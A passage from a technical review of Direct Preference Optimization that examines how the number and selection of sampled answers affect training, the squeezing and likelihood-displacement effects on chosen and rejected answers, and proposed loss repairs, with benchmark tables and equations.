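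Their own method kept every pair among the 16 answers whose score margin passed a threshold, and it did at least as well as keeping only the most extreme pair. Having more data could explain part of its advantage, but they report that it still led on MT-Bench after they cut the number of pairs to match the number of prompts. This was an early sign that a pair can be informative without containing the best and worst answers.

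### What happened with hundreds of samples

Xiao and colleagues tested much larger pools. They started with two versions each of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, one they had fine-tuned themselves and one instruction-tuned by the developer. Each model generated 5 to 200 answers to each prompt from UltraFeedback, and a reward model called ArmoRM scored them. After one pass of DPO, the researchers tested each model on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge compares the model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on 805 questions. They relied mainly on the length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

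These are the results of best-against-worst training for the instruction-tuned Llama model, including a later run with 400 samples.

| Samples per prompt | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 23.8% |
| 2 | 31.9% |
| 5 | 45.2% |
| 20 | 46.9% |
| 60 | 43.0% |
| 200 | 43.1% |
| 400 | 42.0% |

Most of the gain came between two and five samples. The other three models also improved over that range, by 1 to 9 percentage points. With more than five samples, results for the two models that Xiao and colleagues had fine-tuned themselves fluctuated without a steady gain, while the instruction-tuned Mistral model improved slightly and then declined.

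To find out which side of the pair was responsible, Xiao and colleagues picked seven of the 200 answers to each prompt: the best, the worst, and the ones closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. They paired each higher point with each lower one to make 21 data sets, then trained four models on each, for 84 trained models in total. In most cases, the best results came from a chosen answer two standard deviations above the mean and a rejected answer two below. The instruction-tuned Llama model reached 48.18% with this pairing. Pairs from the same end of the distribution did badly. With a chosen answer two standard deviations above the mean and a rejected answer one above, the Llama model reached only 34.63%, though this was still better than no training.

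The run with 400 samples per prompt covered 11 pairings for the same model, and its results show the pattern most clearly.

| Rejected answer | Chosen: the best | Chosen: two standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| The worst | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| One below | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| At the mean | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| One above | 42.3% | 35.2% |
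| Two above | 28.4% | – |

In the first column, where the chosen answer was the best of 400, using an average answer as the rejected one worked almost as well as using one two standard deviations below the mean, and both beat using the worst answer by at least six points. This supports a looser conclusion than that of Xiao and colleagues, who call the point two standard deviations below the mean crucial. The second column favours that point more clearly, but there too the worst answer did about seven points worse than an average one.

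The rule they finally recommend pairs the best of all n answers, as the preferred one, with the worst of five random answers, as the rejected one. With this rule, win rates rose with n for all four models up to 200 samples, except for a slight drop in the instruction-tuned Llama model between 100 and 200. The extra samples made little difference on other kinds of test. The same Llama model solved 76.9% of GSM8K's grade-school mathematics problems after training with 5 samples per prompt and 77.3% with 200, while its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 40.6% to 39.7%.

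### How far the result can be trusted

The gain looks small against the best published baseline. Xiao and colleagues report 49.1% for their method with 400 samples, while Meng and colleagues had published 48.2% for DPO with the best and worst of five. When Xiao and colleagues ran the five-sample baseline themselves, it scored only 45.2%, which makes the gain about 4 points instead of 1. The 4-point comparison is fairer because one team did both runs, but the 1-point comparison shows that another team's DPO training can make up most of the difference without extra samples. Changing the loss made a larger difference still, with Meng and colleagues' SimPO reaching 53.7% with five samples.

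The 49.1% is also for a different rule from the recommended one. It matches the result for pairing the best of 400 answers with the answer two standard deviations below the mean. The results for the recommended worst-of-five rule appear only as plotted curves.

The worst of five samples only roughly approximates an answer two standard deviations below the mean. If scores follow a normal distribution, it lies on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and it falls more than two below in only 11% of cases. The rule probably works anyway because the exact position of the rejected answer matters so little within that range. With this rule, the chosen answer improves as n grows, while the rejected answer is no more extreme than in an ordinary five-sample pipeline.

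Xiao and colleagues report one result per pairing, without repeated runs or error bars. If each of the 805 questions is scored simply as a win or a loss, a win rate near 48% has a standard error of roughly 1.8 points. The 1-point lead over the published baseline is smaller than that, so it could be due to chance.

Some of their extra runs give a rough idea of the training noise. In one test, they also tried rejecting the answer closest to three or four standard deviations below the mean. With 200 normally distributed scores, more than three-quarters of prompts have no answer more than three standard deviations below the mean, so these two rules usually pick the minimum again. The three versions scored 44.1%, 43.6% and 43.1%, while rejecting at two standard deviations below the mean scored 48.1%. The gap of 4 to 5 points with 200 samples, and 7 points with 400, is unlikely to be only training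 noise, at least for this model.

It is harder to rule out that the results depend on the reward model. Xiao and colleagues tested their recommended rule again with a second reward model, Skywork, and the win rate again rose with n before levelling off. But this test did not include best-against-worst training, so it doesn't show whether that method's performance would also decline under Skywork.

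### Why the very worst answer might do harm

Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting. Of the six data sets whose training loss they plotted, the best-against-worst pairs reached the lowest loss, and the loss fell further as n rose from 5 to 400 while the win rate did not improve. But training loss is also low when pairs are easy to tell apart, and with only one pass over the data, the model has little chance to memorise them. It could still overfit in a looser sense, by learning to recognise features peculiar to terrible answers that don't help it tell a good answer from a mediocre one. Measuring the loss on new pairs of ordinary quality would test this.

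They also offer a calculation. For normally distributed scores with standard deviation s, the expected distance between the best and worst of n answers grows roughly as

$$2s\sqrt{2\log n}.$$

They put this distance into the DPO loss, where the sigmoid flattens for large values, and conclude that extreme pairs give a weak learning signal. But the DPO loss does not contain the score margin, and every pair starts with the same weight. The signal can fade only later, if the model learns to separate extreme pairs quickly. That might explain why progress stalls at large n, but not why the model ends up worse than with five samples.

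The loss of variety in the comparisons as n grows, which Pukdee and colleagues measure as connectivity, doesn't explain the difference between the two kinds of pair. Pairs that reject the answer two standard deviations below the mean are just as uniform, and they did well with 400 samples. Lost variety may still limit what a model can learn from either kind.

Odd outliers among the lowest-scoring answers would explain the results better. Among 200 normally distributed scores, the lowest averages 2.75 standard deviations below the mean, and the score two standard deviations below the mean is about the fifth from the bottom. Using the fifth-lowest answer instead of the lowest narrows the score margin by only about 14%, yet the win rate rose by 5 points. Such a small change in margin is unlikely to explain that gain by itself, so the lowest answers probably differ from the others in more than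 score. They may be garbled, cut off or in the wrong language, in which case training teaches the model to avoid text that it almost never writes.

Real score distributions can include such outliers. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) plots the scores of 8,192 answers to each of four prompts and finds that they clearly depart from the normal distribution, especially in the tails. When the lower tail is long, the lowest score can be much further from the fifth-lowest than it would be in a normal distribution. Nobody has yet confirmed the explanation by reading the rejected answers in Xiao and colleagues' data. A direct test would be to remove the broken answers, select the lowest-scoring answer again and see whether the loss in win rate disappears.

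Scorer error may also play a part, since it tends to grow at the extremes. If the scorer ranked some good answers last, DPO would train the model away from them. The GPT-4 check in *West-of-N* is evidence against such reversals, because the order of the pairs became more reliable as n rose to 64, though the scorer and task were different. Errors could still affect what the model learns without reversing any pair, for example if the scorer gives its lowest scores to answers with a harmless style of formatting.

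The outlier explanation would also help explain why Pace and colleagues saw no decline at 64 samples, while Xiao and colleagues' Llama model was already doing worse at 60 than at 20. A reward model that learns to give garbled text a low score has learned something true, and in *West-of-N* the human pairs in the other half of the data still taught it to compare ordinary answers. A policy trained with DPO on extreme pairs alone has no such human pairs to learn from. Pukdee and colleagues' reward models are also consistent with this explanation, since they never did worse with a larger n on UltraFeedback, although their n stopped at 16.

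### How to spend a sampling budget

Each extra sample adds less than the one before. For normally distributed scores, the best of 5 answers averages 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 20 averages 1.87 and the best of 200 averages 2.75. The first 15 extra samples therefore raise the chosen answer's average score by 0.7 standard deviations, and the next 180 raise it by only 0.9. UltraFeedback contains about 64,000 prompts, so drawing 200 samples for each would require generating and scoring nearly 13 million answers.

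Most developers draw only a few samples per prompt. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the best-against-worst pipeline and cites earlier evidence that five samples per prompt are enough for large gains. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* uses four. Both numbers are within the range where Xiao and colleagues found that best-against-worst pairs work well.

A fixed n spends as much on a prompt where all the answers are alike as on one where they vary widely. Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BEACON*, developed a rule that decides when to stop for each prompt. It starts with three answers and uses their scores to estimate the mean m and spread s of the scores, updating both after each new answer. If b is the best score to date and c is the cost of one more answer, sampling continues as long as

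$$s \cdot h\big((b-m)/s\big) > c.$$

The function h gives the highest cost at which another answer is still worth drawing, in units of the spread. It depends on how many answers the model has written and how many more it may write, and it falls as the best score rises further above the mean. If the mean and spread were known exactly, one more answer would raise the best score by an average of 0.083 standard deviations when the best so far is one standard deviation above the mean, and by 0.008 when it is two above. When the answers score almost alike, s is small, so the left-hand side is small and sampling stops early.

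Wan and colleagues mainly tested the rule for answering questions, without any training. On competition mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B reached 54.0% accuracy with an average of 6.5 samples per question, compared with 55.2% when it always drew 32 and kept the best.

They also tried the rule on training data, putting the same model through seven rounds of DPO on mathematics problems. The pairs came either from the best and worst of 16 answers or from an adaptive pool of 3 to 16. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, was similar in both cases, and the adaptive pools shrank in later rounds as the model's answers became more consistent.

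This comparison, which Wan and colleagues call preliminary, changed the scoring as well as the number of samples. In the adaptive version, they adjusted the reward model's scores according to whether the final answer was correct, for example by doubling a positive score for a correct solution and halving it for an incorrect one. The fixed version used the unadjusted scores, so better scoring could have made up for smaller pools. The stopping rule considers only how much the best answer might still improve, so any benefit from a less extreme rejected answer would be a side effect.

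The source of the answers in a pool can matter more than their number. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) studies a DPO-style procedure that adds an answer from GPT-4o to the model's own answers and keeps only pairs with a large enough difference in rating. Varying the number of the model's own answers from 1 to 7 changed the length-controlled win rate by at most 2.1 points, while leaving out the GPT-4o answers lowered it by 6 to 10 points. Xiao and colleagues found that the number of answers had a much larger effect over a similar range, probably because their models had to supply the good answers themselves. When every pool includes a GPT-4o answer, even one answer from the model can be enough to form a pair with a strong chosen answer. Tsai and colleagues ran each setting only once, and they also used GPT-4o as the judge, which may have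 inflated the measured benefit of including its answers.

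## Does training treat the good answer and the bad answer alike?

DPO gives the chosen and rejected answers equal weight in every update, but their probabilities don't change equally. In many training runs, both answers become less likely, with the rejected one falling faster, and the lost probability goes to text that appears in neither. Whether this does harm depends on what that text is.

### Equal weights that fade late

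For one pair, the gradient of the DPO loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\big],\qquad m=\beta\,\big[h(y^+)-h(y^-)\big]$$

where m is the implicit margin. Each term in the square brackets is the direction in parameter space that raises that answer's log-probability fastest. An update moves the parameters along the chosen answer's direction and against the rejected answer's, both with the weight βσ(−m).

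This shared weight starts at 0.5β and falls to 0.12β at an implicit margin of 2 and 0.007β at a margin of 5. With a small β, the model has to change a lot before the weight falls much. At β = 0.1, the weight reaches a tenth of its starting value only when the gap in log-probability has widened by 29, or about 0.1 per token for 300-token answers. At β = 0.5, the gap only has to widen by 6.

The weight depends on how much the log-probability gap between the two answers has changed from the reference model, not on which answer is now more likely. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the loss can therefore fall while the rejected answer remains more likely. Suppose the reference model gives the rejected answer a log-probability 20 higher than the chosen one, and training narrows this gap to 5. At β = 0.1, the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.20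 and the weight has shrunk by almost two-thirds, but the rejected answer is still 148 times as likely. Part of such a gap may only reflect length, because a longer answer usually has a lower total log-probability.

### A ceiling but no floor

A log-probability can fall without limit but cannot rise above zero. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a reference model that gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.4 and the rejected answer 0.1. Raising the chosen answer's probability to 1 adds only 0.92 to the gap between the two log-probabilities. Cutting the rejected answer's probability to 0.001 adds 4.6, and every further cut by a factor of 100 adds another 4.6. The loss can therefore approach zero even if the chosen answer's probability is low, as long as it stays above zero.

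Long answers, though, usually have log-probabilities far below the maximum of 0. In an experiment in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024), the chosen answers had an average log-probability of about −130 before supervised training and −90 after it. They still had plenty of room to rise during DPO, so the maximum alone can't explain why chosen answers so often become less likely. The explanation also has to include how an update to one answer changes the probabilities of others.

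### Suppressing an unlikely answer strengthens the favourite

A language model computes a number called a logit for every possible next token. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The fastest way to lower a token's log-probability is to lower its logit by 1 − p, where p is its probability, and raise every other token's logit by that other token's own probability.

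The table applies one such step to three options.

| | Favourite | Middle option | Unlikely option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Logit change when training pushes down the favourite | −0.3 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| New probability | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Logit change when training pushes down the unlikely option | +0.7 | +0.2 | −0.9 |
| New probability | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

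Pushing down the most likely of the three options spreads its probability over the other two, whereas pushing down the least likely option mostly strengthens the most likely one. In the second case, the middle option loses probability even though its logit rises, because the most likely option's logit rises more. The vector of logit changes is also longer, at 1.16 compared with 0.37 for pushing down the most likely option.

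Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove that in such a model the suppressed option always loses probability and the most likely remaining option always gains. The effect tends to be stronger when the suppressed option is less likely and when the distribution is more peaked.

In DPO, the push on the chosen answer can cancel the squeeze. If the middle option is chosen and the unlikely option is rejected, the two pushes together change the logits by (0, +1, −1). The favourite gains no probability, and the middle option rises from 0.20 to 0.42. But this cancellation only happens where the two answers share all their preceding text. After the first token that differs, the model predicts the rejected answer's tokens in contexts that the chosen answer never reaches, so nothing there directly offsets the downward push.

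Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 language models, with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, on 5,000 preference pairs from existing data sets. They tracked many kinds of answer to 500 of the prompts, including rephrasings of the chosen and rejected answers. During DPO, all of these became less likely, and the probability moved to the tokens the model already rated most likely. The log-probability of the most likely next token, summed over every position of the chosen answer, rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. The most likely token isn't necessarily a good one, so this shift can strengthen whatever habits the model already had. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) links the effect to models that repeat the same phrases.

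Eight passes is far more than the one or two in the recipes described earlier, and these pairs did not come from the model in training. Ren and Sutherland expect less squeezing with on-policy pairs, since a model tends to sample answers to which it gives high probability. The worst of several hundred samples may be an exception. If it is often garbled, as the results of Xiao and colleagues suggest, it contains tokens that the model rarely produces, and pushing those down would mainly raise the probability of the tokens that are already most likely. This could explain why the lowest-scoring answers from large pools did harm, but nobody has measured those answers' token probabilities.

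*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) supports this reading for models that process images and text. It links squeezing to rejected answers that are easy negatives for the model being trained. The loss on these pairs is small, but the fading weight often still leaves too strong a push on the rejected answer.

### When the two answers resemble each other

Training can also make the chosen answer less likely when the two answers closely resemble each other. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) define likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen answers while the preference loss improves. They call it benign if the probability moves to answers that are just as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

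They found both kinds in a setting with one prompt and single-token answers. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, and most of that probability moved to variants such as "yes". When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

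The three-option example can't produce this result because each logit in it can move independently. In a language model, a token's logit is the dot product of the token's vector and a vector that represents the text so far. DPO moves the text's vector along the difference between the chosen and rejected tokens' vectors. If the two tokens have similar meanings, the part their vectors share cancels, and the remaining direction may have little to do with what makes the chosen token right.

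In an invented example, the first coordinate of a token's vector stands for agreement and the second for plainness. "No" is (−1, 1), "Yes" is (1, 1) and "Never" is (−1.5, −1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0.5, 2), so one full step in that direction raises the logit of "No" by 1.5 and that of "Yes" by 2.5. If the starting probabilities are 0.85 for "No", 0.10 for "Yes" and 0.05 for "Never", three steps leave "No" at 0.30 and "Yes" at 0.70. The probability of "Never" is then near zero and the loss is close to its minimum, but the model's most likely answer has changed from "No" to "Yes".

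The same thing happened when Razin and colleagues tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests more often. They sampled two answers per prompt from each model, ranked refusals above other answers, and used a reward model to break ties. This is best-against-worst selection with n = 2. On the training prompts, DPO cut the refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. Refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

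For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so most of the training taught the models to prefer one refusal to another. Pairs of two non-refusals did the same damage when the researchers trained on them separately. A larger n would probably reduce the number of refusal-only pairs, because a single harmful answer among the n would contrast clearly with a refusal. But the models may refuse some prompts almost every time, and the best and worst of many samples for those prompts would still both be refusals.

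To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's internal vectors:

$$\text{CHES}(y^+,y^-)=\langle S(y^+),\,S(y^-)\rangle-\|S(y^+)\|^2$$

Here S(y) is the sum of the model's hidden vectors over the positions of answer y. Researchers ranked pairs from UltraFeedback by this score and trained three models on groups of 512 pairs. Training raised the log-probability of the chosen answers in the lowest-scoring groups and lowered it in higher-scoring groups, with larger drops at higher scores. The number of tokens that differed between the two answers did not predict these drops. High-scoring pairs often had a rejected answer longer than the chosen one, so the score measures length as well as similarity.

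### Gradient entanglement

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, explain the joint movement of the two answers through their gradients. Write g₊ and g₋ for the gradients of the chosen and the rejected answer's log-probability. After one small DPO step,

$$\Delta\log\pi(y^+)\approx C\,\big(\|g_+\|^2-\langle g_+,g_-\rangle\big),\qquad \Delta\log\pi(y^-)\approx C\,\big(\langle g_+,g_-\rangle-\|g_-\|^2\big)$$

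where C is the learning rate times the shared weight βσ(−m). The inner product appears in both expressions, which is what Yuan and colleagues call gradient entanglement. The gap between the answers always widens or stays the same, but there are three ways for it to widen:

- If the inner product is smaller than both squared lengths, the chosen answer rises and the rejected one falls.
- If it lies between them and g₋ is longer, both answers fall.
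- If it lies between them and g₊ is longer, both answers rise.

For example, suppose the chosen answer's gradient g₊ has length 1, the rejected answer's gradient g₋ has length 2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. Their inner product is 1.2, so the chosen answer's log-probability changes by −0.2C and the rejected answer's by −2.8C. Yuan and colleagues often found longer gradients for rejected answers, and when they trained Mistral-7B on summaries with DPO, both log-probabilities fell.

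Shared wording makes the inner product of the two answers' gradients larger. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets, using pairs that differed only in the words "positive" and "negative". Training made the chosen answer more likely when it was only that word, but less likely when both answers continued with identical text, and the drop was larger when that text was longer. The gradients diverge on the tokens where the answers differ, but on the identical tokens that follow, training both raises and lowers the probability of the same words in nearly the same context.

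The one-word result seems to contradict that of Razin and colleagues, but the conditions differed. Yuan and colleagues' single-token proof keeps the text's vector fixed, and their experiment used opposite labels and a smaller model. Both teams agree that long, similar answers are risky. Because of this risk, *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025), whose pairs differ by only one phrase or token, replaces DPO with a loss that separately rewards a higher probability for the chosen answer and a lower one for the rejected answer.

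Choosing the best and worst of n answers should reduce the risk from resemblance but may increase the risk of squeezing. The chosen answer loses probability when the cosine times the length of g₋ exceeds the length of g₊. The best and worst answers probably share less text than two random samples do, which should lower the cosine. But g₋ tends to be long when the rejected answer is unlikely or has many tokens, and both may be true of the worst answer. Filters on score margin and length, like those in the LLM-jp-4 recipe, should reduce some of this risk, though the recipe's developers added the length filter for another reason.

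Training can lower the chosen answer's probability without making the model worse. The best of five samples is only one of many good answers, and the probability may move to others that are equally good. In experiments by Yuan and colleagues, SimPO, which divides each log-probability by the answer's length, lowered the average log-probability per token of both the chosen and the rejected answer. Yet it beat DPO in tests by Meng and colleagues. A drop is riskier when a small change of wording reverses the meaning, or when the model is meant to learn the chosen text itself, such as a worked solution from a stronger model.

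### Repairs

Most repairs strengthen the push on the chosen answer or limit the push on the rejected one.

The simplest fix adds a supervised term, −α log π(y⁺), to the DPO loss. This raises the weight on the chosen answer's log-probability to βσ(−m) + α and leaves the rejected answer's weight at βσ(−m). In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, losses with such a term consistently raised the chosen answer's probability. In the refusal experiment, the supervised term prevented the drop in refusals. Razin and colleagues got higher refusal rates by keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected similarity scores. That method discards nearly all the data, and the refusal rate fell again when they kept more than 15% of the pairs.

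The supervised term can also dominate training. With the common values β = 0.1 and α = 1, its push on the chosen answer starts out 20 times as strong as DPO's, and the ratio grows as the DPO weight shrinks. When Cho and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with the combined loss for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback, the probability of the chosen answers rose towards 100%, which took the model far from the reference model. Such a long run exaggerates the problem, but the result shows that α needs tuning.

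DPO-Positive, a 2024 method, adds a penalty only when the chosen answer falls below its reference probability. It replaces the implicit margin inside the sigmoid with

$$m-\lambda\max\big(0,\,-\beta h(y^+)\big).$$

When the chosen answer's probability is above its reference value, the penalty is zero and the loss is ordinary DPO. Cho and colleagues object that the loss can still reach its minimum by driving the rejected answer's probability to zero. In their toy example, the loss did little to raise the chosen answer's probability. In the run with the Qwen model, however, that probability did rise, and the model stayed close to the reference.

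Their own method, Bounded-DPO, limits what training can gain from the rejected answer. In the loss, it replaces the rejected answer's probability with the mixture

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y^-)=\lambda\,\pi_\theta(y^-)+(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-).$$

With λ = 0.5, the mixture never drops below half the reference probability, so lowering the rejected answer's probability can add at most log 2, or about 0.69, to the gap. Any further increase has to come from the chosen answer. For a single pair, Cho and colleagues prove that the chosen answer keeps at least 1 − λ of its reference probability as long as the loss falls at every step.

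This bound is strict for long answers. The push on the rejected answer starts at half the push on the chosen one. Once the rejected answer's log-probability has fallen by 5, which is less than 0.02 per token for a 300-token answer, the push on it is below 1% of the push on the chosen answer. After that, the method is close to supervised training on the chosen answers with a shrinking weight, so it probably depends more on good chosen answers than DPO does.

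Cho and colleagues compared the four losses on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, and on the GSM8K math problems.

| Loss | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO with supervised term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

Bounded-DPO came first in all three columns, beating the next best loss by 0.7 to 1.0 points. The ranking is uncertain because each setting had only one run, and a score on 541 prompts has a standard error of nearly 2 points.

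Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, ask how much more weight the chosen answer needs. Let r be its weight divided by the rejected answer's, and ρ the cosine between the two gradients. If ρ is positive, the chosen answer holds steady or rises and the rejected one holds steady or falls when

$$\rho\,\frac{\|g_-\|}{\|g_+\|}\;\le\; r\;\le\;\frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\|g_-\|}{\|g_+\|}.$$

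In the example with gradient lengths 1 and 2 and a cosine of 0.6, r must be between 1.2 and 3.3. DPO always has r = 1, which is too low. Chen and colleagues adjust the weights during training so that r equals the ratio of the lengths, here 2, as Yuan and colleagues had also suggested. The chosen answer then changes by +0.57C instead of −0.2C, and the rejected one by −1.1C instead of −2.8C. The gap widens more slowly, by 1.7C instead of 2.6C. As the two gradients become more alike, their cosine ρ approaches 1 and the range for r narrows to a single point, which leaves little room for reweighting when the answers are nearly identical.

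The method takes little extra compute because it estimates the gradient lengths from the output layer alone. Training Mistral-7B with a small set of added parameters took 11.4 hours instead of 11, and training all of Pythia-410M took 59 minutes instead of 50. The average score over six benchmarks rose from 24.3 to 36.4 for DPO on Mistral-7B, but only from 44.8 to 45.3 on Qwen2.5-7B.

The Mistral result warrants caution. On three of the six benchmarks, the DPO run without reweighting had the same scores, to two decimals, as a run with another loss that solved no mathematics problems. Yet this DPO run solved 37.6% of GSM8K, as many as the runs that trained successfully. A fault in the evaluation could produce this pattern. Even if the scores are correct, the 12-point gain from reweighting came from fixing a failed run, since most other losses reached about 36 on the same model without it.

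Ren and Sutherland's fix changes the stage before DPO, while DPO itself stays the same. They first train the model to imitate both the chosen and the rejected answers, so that the rejected ones are no longer unlikely when DPO begins to suppress them. Before DPO, this made the model slightly worse, and it won 47% of comparisons against a model trained the usual way. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. After six, its win rates fell to 67% and 54%. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) analyses squeezing in the same simplified classifier and proposes changing the optimiser instead, so that it accounts for how the loss behaves under small shifts in the logits.

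### The rejected answer's role changes during training

A proof about one update does not establish what happens over thousands of updates. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) examined whole training runs of Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B on UltraFeedback. They used the trained model's answers to new prompts as endpoints. For earlier checkpoints, they calculated separately whether the push on the chosen answers and the push on the rejected answers moved the model towards or away from those endpoints.

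In tests with Pythia on new prompts from UltraFeedback, the push on the chosen answers accounted for most of the model's movement towards its later behaviour, and the push on the rejected answers had no clear effect in that direction. On prompts from a different data set, the chosen answers moved the model towards its later behaviour early in training while the rejected answers held it back, and these roles reversed later. Squeezing may therefore shape what a model does on unfamiliar prompts, but only in the later part of training.

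In separate tests, Wang and colleagues removed the rejected-answer term early in training and the chosen-answer term late in training, and the win rate fell both times. They interpret the opposing term as a form of regularisation that keeps the model from moving too far in one direction.

They then designed a version of DPO that gradually shifts weight from the chosen to the rejected answers. It achieved higher average win rates on AlpacaEval than standard DPO for Pythia-2.8B, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama3-8B, over three runs each. This seems to conflict with the removal tests, because the schedule weakens each term in the phase where removing it did harm. The results can both hold if some opposition is necessary but standard DPO applies too much. Comparing several fixed strengths in each phase would test this explanation.

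## Does the quality of the chosen answer matter more than the gap?

The quality of the chosen answer and its gap from the rejected answer both matter. A model gains less when the chosen answers are far worse than what it already writes, and it gains little from pairs with almost no gap. The evidence is divided on whether better chosen answers keep helping once they match the model's own.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* argues that the quality of the chosen answer matters most, and that a wide gap helps mainly because it tends to come with a better chosen answer. Geng and colleagues argue that the gap can be enough to improve a model, even when both answers are worse than what that model can write. Different starting models can't explain the disagreement, because both teams ran their main experiments on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had been trained on example conversations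 but not yet on preferences.

### The argument from coverage

The first argument that the chosen answer's quality matters more is about coverage, meaning whether the data contain excellent answers at all. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* states a theorem that a DPO step leaves the probability of an excellent answer unchanged if that answer never appears in the comparisons. If it does appear, its probability rises when it wins more often than the model predicts. For example, if an answer wins 90% of its comparisons, training makes it more likely when the model's implicit rewards predict 70% and less likely when they predict 95%.

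The theorem can hold only if training changes each answer's probability separately. But in a language model, an update also shifts the probabilities of answers outside the pair. Excellent answers missing from the data may therefore become more likely, even though DPO does not directly raise their probability.

The paper also says it is unreasonable to expect the trained model's answers to be much better than the chosen ones. Its formula for DPO's optimum, given earlier, supports this when β = 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference model, but at the usual smaller values of β, that optimum lies beyond the chosen answers.

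The paper acknowledges that a model learns nothing from DPO when chosen and rejected answers have the same distribution, but it predicts little benefit from making the rejected answer worse once the two clearly differ. It attributes the benefit of drawing more candidates mostly to the higher quality of the best one.

### When DPO reduces to imitation

The paper's other theoretical result concerns a simplified online version of DPO. The chosen answers are fixed in advance and come from people or a stronger model, while the rejected answers are fresh random samples from the model in training. If β is small, every pair has a weight close to β/2. The push against the model's own samples then averages to zero, because probabilities always sum to one:

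$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=0$$

Only the push towards the chosen answers is left, plus a weak penalty for moving away from the reference model:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}\;\approx\;\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)\big]+\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)$$

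The first term is the loss of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. In an experiment that supports the result, online DPO on UltraFeedback prompts reached a length-controlled win rate of 37.6% on AlpacaEval 2, and supervised fine-tuning on the same chosen answers reached 35.8%. On prompts from Open Assistant 2, a smaller set of conversations, the win rates were 19.0% and 18.7%. Across both sets of prompts and five benchmarks, online DPO scored higher in nine of ten comparisons, but always by less than 2 points.

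This result does not hold for worst-of-n selection. The worst of several samples is not a random sample of the model's output, so the push against it does not average to zero. The approximation also becomes less accurate during training, because the weights move away from β/2 as the implicit margins grow.

### Changing one answer at a time

The main experiments in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* used five answers to each prompt, taken from existing data and other models. The researchers scored the answers with a Skywork reward model and labelled them best, high, medium, low and worst. The table gives results for 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, averaged over three runs. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. The last column averages five benchmarks, the three in the table plus IFEval and GSM8K.

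| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 12.7 | 62.1 | 46.8 | 54.5 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 64.8 | 62.2 | 64.3 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 63.4 | 58.6 | 62.8 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 63.3 | 59.4 | 62.8 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 62.5 | 58.7 | 62.0 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 63.7 | 61.3 | 62.5 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 62.1 | 58.0 | 60.2 |
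| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 61.4 | 56.1 | 59.8 |

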